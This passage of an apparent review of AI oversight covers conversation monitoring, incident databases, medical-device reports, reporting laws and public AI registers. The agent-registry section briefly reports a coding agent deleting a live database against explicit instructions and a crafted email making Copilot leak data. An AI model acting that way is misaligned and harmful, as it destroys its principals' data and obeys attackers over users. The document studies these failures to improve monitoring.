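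The same Chinese article summarises OpenAI's first report on teenage users. On average, these users spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. When reminded to take a break, nearly half pause or stop within five minutes. OpenAI takes the second figure as evidence that its reminders work, but showing this would require a comparison with similar teenagers who saw no reminder, since many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway.

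### Grouped patterns and donated transcripts

All these methods involve software, and sometimes people, reading private conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, reduces this exposure by reporting on groups of conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. A model describes each group, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. The groups can reveal uses that nobody had thought to screen for.

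Reporting conversations only in groups loses detail. If each group had to contain at least 500 conversations, a failure that occurred in 200 might be hidden in a broad group such as "emotional support". Group descriptions also cannot show how one person's conversations changed over several weeks, or what happened to that person afterwards.

Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that much of the danger lies in these changes over time. Someone may sleep less, withdraw from other people and become more certain of a false belief without the chatbot writing anything a screen would flag. The paper proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, and that consenting patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers would store names separately and work in secure systems with strict access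 controls.

Linked records would show outcomes that transcripts don't. Two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Full transcripts can also correct the record of a single case. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found previously unknown facts by reading all of one user's conversations from three weeks of growing paranoia.

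Donors would not be typical users. People who had a bad experience may be more eager to take part, while those in the deepest crisis may be unable to. Users who have died cannot consent. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Final Days* that a bereaved mother has called on OpenAI to give researchers access to such users' conversations.

Studies of rare harms also need many participants. In an earlier example, 200 of 100,000 chatbot users and 300 of 100,000 equally distressed non-users went to hospital for self-harm in a year. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Morrin therefore also recommends measuring more common effects soon after a conversation, such as how sure people feel about a belief, how strongly they want to continue and how well they sleep that night.

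### California's reporting duty

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will produce public figures with far less detail. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes it as one of the first state laws to require chatbots to flag and redirect suicidal thoughts. The law, enacted in 2025, also requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify any users.

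The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If the screen in the first example triggered a referral for every flag, its operator would report 10,470 referrals for 500 at-risk conversations. An operator whose screen missed nearly everyone at risk might report only a few and appear to have safer users. The state could learn much more if operators also reported the number of conversations, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed and the results of sampling unflagged conversations.

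### Monitoring shared abilities in hospitals

Hospitals use language models for many tasks, and each task may produce too few errors to reveal a problem. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they rely on, such as summarising, translating or extracting information.

They argue that traditional medical AI learns one task from one population, so its performance is bound to decline as patients change. Hospitals cannot assume the same decline in a general-purpose language model, because it was not trained for a particular hospital task. The model's performance depends more on its instructions, the length and style of the input, how current its knowledge is and how staff use it. A weakness in one of these areas can affect every task that uses the same ability.

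In one example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out important information in each task, but analysts see no pattern until they look at all three tasks together. They then find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital shortens the input for all three tasks.

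To see when combining tasks helps, suppose a hospital's reviewers check 100 outputs from each of three tasks every month and normally find errors in 2%. The hospital could investigate when any one task has at least six errors, or when all three together have at least 11. Either rule would give a false alarm in 4–5% of months.

| What goes wrong | Chance of an alarm that month: separate checks | Combined check |
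|---|---|---|
| Errors rise to 5% in all three tasks | 77% | 89% |
| Errors rise to 10% in one task only | 94% | 83% |

The combined check is better at detecting a shared weakness, but good results from two tasks can hide a failure in the third. A hospital would therefore benefit from using both the combined check and a separate check for each task, although this would increase false alarms unless the hospital raised the thresholds.

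Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They also acknowledge that many of the proposed measures need human review, and that the AI judges that could automate others need checking too. Staff may also use language models privately without telling the hospital, which then cannot monitor that use. The paper relies on reasoning and hypothetical examples and reports no hospital trial. A first test could replay stored outputs with known faults, some shared across tasks and some confined to one, and compare how quickly each kind of check detects them.

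## Databases of AI incidents

An AI company can search conversations with its own systems for signs of harm, but outsiders mostly learn of harm from news stories, lawsuits and reports to regulators. Incident databases collect these accounts. They can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but they are a poor guide to how often those failures happen.

### How four databases gather reports

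*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known public databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, most of whom submit news articles they come across. Human editors group the articles about each event into one incident, which can be any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

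The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit reported months after a death as a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. For both reasons, its larger total does not mean it has found six times as many harmful events as the AIID.

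MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical-device reports, depends on a legal duty to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. They normally have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

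The newest of the four, *The Agent Incident Registry*, covers AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a computer's command line. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second checked them all but could see the first's choices, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. Despite its name, this is an incident database rather than a behaviour registry, because it has no records of tasks that agents completed safely.

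The registry's most useful feature is that it separates actual harm from demonstrated weakness. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which the registry classifies as harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

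| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

38% of the records involve actual harm, but this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 27% even if no agent behaved differently.

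The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 8% of those about assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But a far larger share of the records about autonomous agents came from real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full database so that each group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

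The registry is better suited to finding gaps in safety tests. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a published test of agents, involve an attacker. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker show that such a test leaves out an important kind of accident. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, which is that the team's employer sells security products for agents.

### Why the number of reports can rise

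The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

If use of an AI system triples, the rate of harm per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to cover each case, the number of database entries triples even though each use is half as dangerous.

Many harms never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 70% of cases passed each step, only about 12% would pass all six. A database will probably include a shocking chatbot reply that spreads online in English, but it will probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

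A rise in incident reports can be hard to interpret, as with the TruDi Navigation System, a device for sinus surgery. It had been on the market for about three years when its maker announced in 2021 that it had added AI. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which carries Reuters' findings, the FDA had by then received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the update, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

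The longer period after the update cannot explain an increase of this size, but more operations or more diligent reporting might. In Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the device's current owner says that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair description of what such reports can prove, but they still should not be ignored. The owner could help explain the increase by publishing the number of operations before and after the update.

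### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate greater danger from greater use. An analyst starts with a precise question in a fixed form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happened in a given period? The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in each of two periods, using the best evidence available:

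1. direct measurement, such as official crash filings
2. a combination of partial sources
3. the judgement of experts
4. abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the directions in which the rate and the exposure are moving determine the trajectory.

| | Exposure is rising | Exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
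| **Harm per exposure is rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure is falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Receding: continue the current approach |

These labels describe direction, not size. Under "mitigating", the total amount of harm can still grow if exposure rises faster than the rate falls.

The paper gives no estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In its main source, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so there is no usable measure of exposure. Withholding an estimate is more useful here than guessing because it shows governments which figure they need to collect.

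Comparing two periods shows the correct trend even when reporting is poor, as long as the database captures the same share of harms in both, even if that share is only 5%. In another of the paper's cases, which it classifies as mitigating, reported crashes of automated vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The United States loosened its reporting rules in June 2025, which may explain some of that fall.

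### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main case study is about conversations in which American users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations the AI encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. It found 12 for 2025, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The other three were composite entries describing a general pattern, and two of these accounted for nearly the whole range. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote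 harm.

Neither entry measures the harm in question. A user can show signs of suicidal thoughts and get a good answer, and a harmful character is not the same as a harmful conversation. The paper treats database counts as a lower bound on harm, but 10,014 is not a valid lower bound. The individual cases alone rose from two to six, which is too few to show a trend. The paper's own procedure is to abstain when either period has fewer than three matches.

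Duplicates can inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the team removed duplicates and general articles, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

The paper's main estimate therefore comes from other sources:

- **Users.** From ChatGPT's user numbers and market share, the team estimated that American weekly users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
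- **Exposure.** The team applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to this total, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
- **Harm.** Using OpenAI's tests, the team assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

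Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. They conclude that chatbots were becoming safer per use even though total harm was increasing.

The fall in the rate depends entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The team also applied the results to every company's chatbots. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other companies' chatbots that never improved, the overall rate would still have fallen to about 42%. But if OpenAI's improvements in tests did not carry over to real conversations, there would be little evidence of any fall.

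The team also ran a simulation to express its uncertainty. The resulting weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. These are not ordinary probabilities, because an adjustment moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable". By the paper's formulas, about 82% of the simulated results are mitigating before that adjustment. The team also treated errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although it calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would affect harm and exposure equally and leave the rate unchanged, while an error in the share of bad responses would affect the rate directly.

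Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that incident reports are the wrong tool for harms this private and widespread, and recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

### What device reports reveal about medical AI

Babic and colleagues found 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to a set of 823 AI devices. A system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app accounted for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. That figure seems too high, because the four largest product categories in their table contain only 82%.

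Many reports lack basic facts. None gives the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% do not show whether the reporter was a health professional. The categories can also mislead. Both reports classified as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, and neither gives any reason to think that the device was involved. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. MAUDE lists it as an injury, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

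The number of reports is also a poor guide to how serious a problem is. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, some from people who had used it incorrectly, for example with expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients' hearts had only two, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer may have many reports because it is unusually diligent about filing them.

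Some AI failures do not show up in individual reports. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. A behaviour registry with confirmed diagnoses could reveal this. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send regulators quarterly updates on performance and on significant changes in training data or conditions of use.

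### Predicting recalls with PROACTIVE-AI

Grasel and colleagues use public data to predict which medical AI devices will be recalled. Their PROACTIVE-AI dashboard also shows trends in approvals and recalls, and links each device to the earlier products its approval relied on. The prediction model uses details such as the manufacturer, the medical specialty and the number of patients in clinical trials. The team trained and tested it on 59 recalled devices and 1,243 others.

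On 261 devices held back for testing, the model had an accuracy of 98.1% and an AUROC of 0.96. The published figures imply that it identified 10 of the 12 recalled devices and raised three false alarms. A model that predicted no recalls would have had an accuracy of 95.4%. With only 12 recalled devices, the true detection rate could be from about 52% to 98%.

A more serious problem is that the data on recalled and non-recalled devices came from two files with different structures, one with 82 columns and the other with 21. The team filled gaps with a language model, mostly for the recalled devices. The prediction model may therefore have learned to recognise which file a device came from, or how the language model fills gaps. The language model's training data might also have included some of the recalls. A fairer test would prepare both groups the same way, train the prediction model on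 older devices and have it predict later recalls.

Even an accurate prediction of recalls would not measure safety, because most recalls are voluntary and depend on whether the manufacturer finds a fault and decides to act. The dashboard's recall data come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which reports 182 recalls, affecting 60 of 950 devices. Most of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 27 were for physical or biochemical hazards. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. The companies may also sell more devices or look harder for faults.

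*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared recalls with other warning signs for 903 devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices with a report or notice, 56 had no recall. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so a model trained on recalls may partly be predicting which products contain hardware.

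A low score on PROACTIVE-AI could therefore mean that a device is safe, that few hospitals use it, or that its manufacturer is slow to act. A hospital could reasonably question the vendor about a high score, but a low score would not justify skipping its own checks.

### What the law requires companies to report

Medical devices and automated cars have their own reporting rules. Mengesha and colleagues describe the laws that cover AI more generally as narrower.

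| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | State government |
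| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | State government |

The EU's duty for high-risk systems begins only when that part of the Act takes effect. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would consider serious. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify under the California or New York law. California's separate law on companion chatbots will not require reports of individual cases either.

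The public may see little of this information. According to the paper, none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports, and the EU has no duty to combine those that reach its different authorities. The paper also states that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reporting as of May 2026, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) had already listed China and South Korea as requiring it. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government, which may not count as incident reporting under a narrower definition.

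In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 American reporting systems, most of which give the public at least some access. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest.

Voluntary reporting works badly if people expect punishment for it. Wei and Heim point to American aviation, where NASA collects voluntary safety reports on behalf of the agency that regulates airlines. NASA guarantees anonymity and can offer some legal protection, and the public can read anonymised versions of the reports. An equivalent for AI would need a similarly independent host. Wei and Heim argue that a system for learning from mistakes should usually be separate from one that holds companies responsible.

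## Public registers of AI systems

When an AI system fails in one place, regulators need to know who else is using it. They could look this up in a public register of AI systems, which many governments now publish. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 69 active registers worldwide by 2024. Most registers describe what each system is for and who is responsible for it, but include little about how well it works.

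### The EU database, field by field

The EU's AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment. The second covers a list of uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. *AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) analyses the Act's rules for registering systems in the EU's public database, which apply only to the listed uses. Aidoc's bleed detector would therefore probably be missing from the database, unless regulators treated it as an emergency triage system, which is a listed use. Driverless taxis would be missing too, because vehicles have their own legislation.

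The table lists what the provider of a hypothetical hiring tool would have to enter. The last column shows which of these details the Act also requires for police and border systems.

| Provider's entry | Invented example | Also required for police and border systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name, address and contact details | A software firm in Dublin | Yes |
| Trade name and any other identifying reference | CV Ranker, reference CR-2 | Yes |
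| Intended purpose | Ranks job applicants for recruiters | Yes |
| Data used and operating logic | CVs and job descriptions, scored for similarity | No |
| Market status | On sale | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if any | None | No |
| Countries where it is available | Ireland and Germany | Yes |
| Declaration that it complies with the Act | Copy attached | No |
| Instructions for use | Copy attached | No |

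A public authority that uses the tool must add its own entry, with a link to the provider's entry and a summary of how the tool might affect people's fundamental rights. Private employers do not have to register, so a job applicant could not use the database to find out which companies rank CVs this way. Entries for police and border systems go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries leave out the summary of effects on rights. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

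The database has no field for an error rate, the number of applicants ranked or the date of the last test. The identifying reference might include a version number, but there is no separate field for one. The provider also doesn't have to name any general-purpose model inside the tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers a hiring system that relies on another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. If that company updated its model, the rankings could change while the database entry stayed the same.

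The database was not yet open to the public when Peljto and colleagues looked for it in February 2026.

### Logs and monitoring plans

The Act requires much more informative records than the database will hold. High-risk systems, including those classed as high-risk because they are medical devices, must automatically log events while in use. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, take this to mean recording model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. The Act's wording is more general, but logs this detailed would contain most of what a behaviour registry needs.

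Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a small site. The clinic with 12 bleeds a month would need about 11 months to detect a doubling of the odds of a miss. By then it could have deleted the first five months of logs.

Providers must also collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand to see. The Act does not require anyone to publish the logs, the plan or the results. Under these rules, the bleed detector would have logs and a monitoring plan but probably no public entry, while the hiring tool would have a public entry without its monitoring results.

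### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The duty to register depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so the database will have few entries before then. A model already on the market by the relevant date generally does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

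Providers that conclude their system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though it is for a listed use, must still register it. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty, but the European Union kept it and shortened the form. Keeping the duty was right, because without it the public could not know which providers had exempted themselves. Providers must also document their reasoning and show it to national authorities on request.

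The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation, but if two makers of similar software measure different things, nobody will be able to compare their results. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may also limit certain duties, including logging, where existing product law gives at least equal protection.

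### Following the same AI through US federal inventories

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tried to follow individual uses through three releases. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over.

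Matching should have been easy, but the 2024 file had no identification numbers, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no number at all. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. Software linked entries with the same number or title, or where one title began with the other.
2. For the rest, it scored every possible pair on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices. An algorithm then proposed the best overall set of one-to-one matches.
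3. One researcher read the high-scoring pairs and marked each as accepted, rejected or uncertain.

The scores alone were not enough to establish whether two entries described the same use. The researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use with a score of 0.51, but could not decide about two similarly named virtual assistants that scored 0.56. The team linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, or 62% of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have ended the other 801, or only renamed, merged or split them. The team could trace only 150 uses through all three years.

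Even the linked entries were hard to compare because the questions changed. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2025 version dropped a question about whether documentation such as performance figures was available for review, and another about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

Agencies could also avoid questions by reclassifying a use. In 2025, they had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that they classed as "high-impact". Of 272 uses that were linked across both years and classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were not classed as high-impact in 2025. For 16 of these, the agency had to explain why a use presumed to be high-impact was not. The other 28 were classed as "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. The Department of Veterans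 Affairs (VA) reported the same output for two ultrasound products but classed only one as high-impact.

Some descriptions became less informative between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the VA listed the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medications, and stated that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. It left these questions blank in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's entry for its Hurricane Score, used in immigration cases, mentioned false positives and bias in 2024 but only false positives in 2025. The department had also reported an established appeals process in 2024, but in 2025 it said that the law ruled out appeals. Neither 2025 entry explained the changes.

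Most of the gains and losses came from how particular agencies filled in the form. Across four questions that agencies had to answer in both years, the Department of Justice supplied 89% of the new answers in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared. The VA later completed its risk-management answers for most uses, so some of the blanks were temporary.

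Das and colleagues point out that an answer can disappear because the question was dropped, the agency reclassified the use, the agency left the field blank, or the AI itself changed. The latest file looks the same in all four cases. They recommend permanent identifiers to connect each entry to its earlier versions. Because identifiers alone would not explain a missing answer, they also recommend a record of what changed and why.

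One person judged the uncertain matches, and there was no set of known matches to test the method against, so its error rate is unknown. The sample also favours uses whose names stayed similar, so descriptions of the 801 unlinked uses may have changed even more.

### What two German registers leave out

Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms from the outside. MaKI, whose full name means "marketplace of AI opportunities", covers public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme covers 1,305 projects, mostly in research and industry. Participation in both appears to be voluntary.

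The criteria came from a 2025 proposal for a national German register. Its main goals were to inform the public about AI in use, strengthen trust, allow dialogue and oversight, gather information in one place and connect with the EU database. The team turned these goals into checklists and rated each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to check from outside. Every item had equal weight, so leaving out an institution's logo counted as much as leaving out an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The individual findings are therefore more useful than the overall scores.

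Both platforms described the basic purpose of each system reasonably well. MaKI also had fields for data-protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the team analysed. Neither platform had an entry from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office or Federal Police, despite reports that German police use AI. Because registration is voluntary, the lack of entries does not show that the police use no AI. The report cited as an example concerns police in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, so it does not show how many federal systems are missing.

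Members of the public could search both sites, and MaKI let them export data. They could not comment on individual entries, and the team found no guides to using the registers. MaKI's "AI method" field mixed techniques with areas of application, which made systems hard to compare. The researchers tried the sites themselves and did not test them with the public, so the audit shows which features are missing but not how well people understand the entries.

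### Registers for approval and registers for disclosure

Governments can also use a register to control which systems reach the market. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's register, which companies must join before launching a service, with Britain's, which gives the public information about AI in government.

| | China | Britain |
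|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Companies with public-facing AI services | Central government and some other public bodies |
| Size | 5,822 entries by November 2025 | About 80 by 2025 |
| What they file | Security self-assessment, product details and monthly users; for large models, also test sets and blocked keywords | Purpose, workings, data, risks and impact assessments |
| What the public sees | Basic facts such as the company, product and purpose | Both the summary and the detailed record |
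| When they update it | Within ten working days of a change | When the organisation considers a change substantive |
| Penalty for not registering | Blocked launch, removal from app stores or fines | None |

The Chinese register collects more of the information that monitoring requires, such as the number of monthly users, which is a rough measure of exposure. But the public does not see this figure, and outsiders cannot see how well officials check what companies submit. For generative AI, the required safeguards focus on national security, misinformation and harmful content, so approval is little evidence that a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

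Britain publishes much more about each system, but nobody outside the organisation verifies the entries. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police registered a tool for assessing the risk of further domestic abuse. In the entry, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and Pi and colleagues learned from another source that the project was on hold. Someone who read only the register would have thought the tool was still being prepared for deployment.

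### First step or false reassurance?

Supporters see registers as the first step towards monitoring, because regulators cannot check systems they do not know about. A complete list would let regulators choose systems to inspect, trace a faulty model to its other users and find systems that nobody monitors. Preparing an entry can also improve an organisation's practice. Peljto and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and how they managed its risks.

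Some monitoring works without a public register. Assess-AI collects results directly from hospitals, and American regulators collect crash reports directly from car companies. A government register is most useful for finding systems that such schemes don't cover, so it has to be close to complete.

Critics argue that registers appear open while leaving out the most contentious systems, a practice they call "ethics theater". Peljto and colleagues cite research on the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki, which covered mostly uncontroversial uses and excluded welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. In the Dutch study, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

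The evidence that these registers are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that they mislead the public is weaker. None of the American, German or Chinese-British studies tested what readers believed after using a register. In the American case, outsiders could find the 44 reclassified uses only because the agencies had published their earlier answers. An incomplete register can therefore support useful scrutiny if it keeps old entries and shows which organisations are exempt or have not reported.

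### Fields that would record behaviour

The 2025 American file has no fields for a system's version, measured results, date of last check or incidents. It records whether some high-impact systems have ongoing monitoring, but not what the monitoring found. An invented entry for the bleed detector shows what the four missing fields could add.

| New field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | ICH-02-RT, in use since 1 February 2026 |
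| Measured result | Flagged 30 of 36 bleeds reported by radiologists in March 2026 |
| Date of last check | 31 March 2026; next check due 30 June |
| Incidents and exposure | One delayed diagnosis in 12,000 scans over the past year |

The version field connects the other three to a particular piece of software. The result needs its raw numbers, because a percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. If a system flagged 30 of 36 reported bleeds, the rate is 83%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 92%. The same rate over a year, 360 of 432, would narrow the interval to about 80–87%. The result also needs its comparison source, which here was radiologists' reports, not confirmed diagnoses.

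After the version, the date of the last check would be the easiest field to add. It reveals nothing commercially sensitive, and an overdue check would have shown, without an investigation, that the British police entry had been neglected. The number of incidents is harder to interpret and needs a measure of exposure beside it, such as how often the system is used.

Each check should add a new row and leave the old ones in place. If agencies checked all 3,611 uses in the 2025 American inventory every three months, they would add only 14,444 rows a year. Most of the work would be in taking the measurements, and agencies could start with the systems that can do the most harm.

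Each site should report results as well as the provider, because a good national average can hide one hospital where the software fails. The EU database already has separate entries for providers and for public authorities that use their systems, so it could hold both sets of results. Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect performance data anyway, so publishing a few agreed figures would add relatively little work.

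With these fields, a system register would become a basic behaviour registry. Analysts could use it to see whether a particular version had got worse, but they would still need the records of individual scans to find out whether that version missed more bleeds in older patients or on one make of scanner.

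## How organisations run, act on and audit their monitoring

A register can publish a system's results only if an organisation has measured them. The best evidence on how many organisations measure results comes from surveys of American hospitals. Conteh and colleagues' review of hospital AI cites survey figures that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024 and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy, but neither figure means quite what the review suggests.

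### Where the 58.1% figure comes from

Conteh and colleagues took the first figure from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. The US government office that funds the survey published its own analysis in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The association invites the chief executive of every American hospital to take part, and the chief information officer usually answers. A total of 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals responded in 2024, a response rate of 51%.

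The monitoring question applied only to the 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Respondents stated what share of their models the hospital had evaluated on its own data. One of the three kinds of evaluation listed was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring".

| Share of models monitored | Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 |
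|---|---|
| All or most | 58% |
| Some or few | 20% |
| None | About 3% |
| Don't know | 18% |

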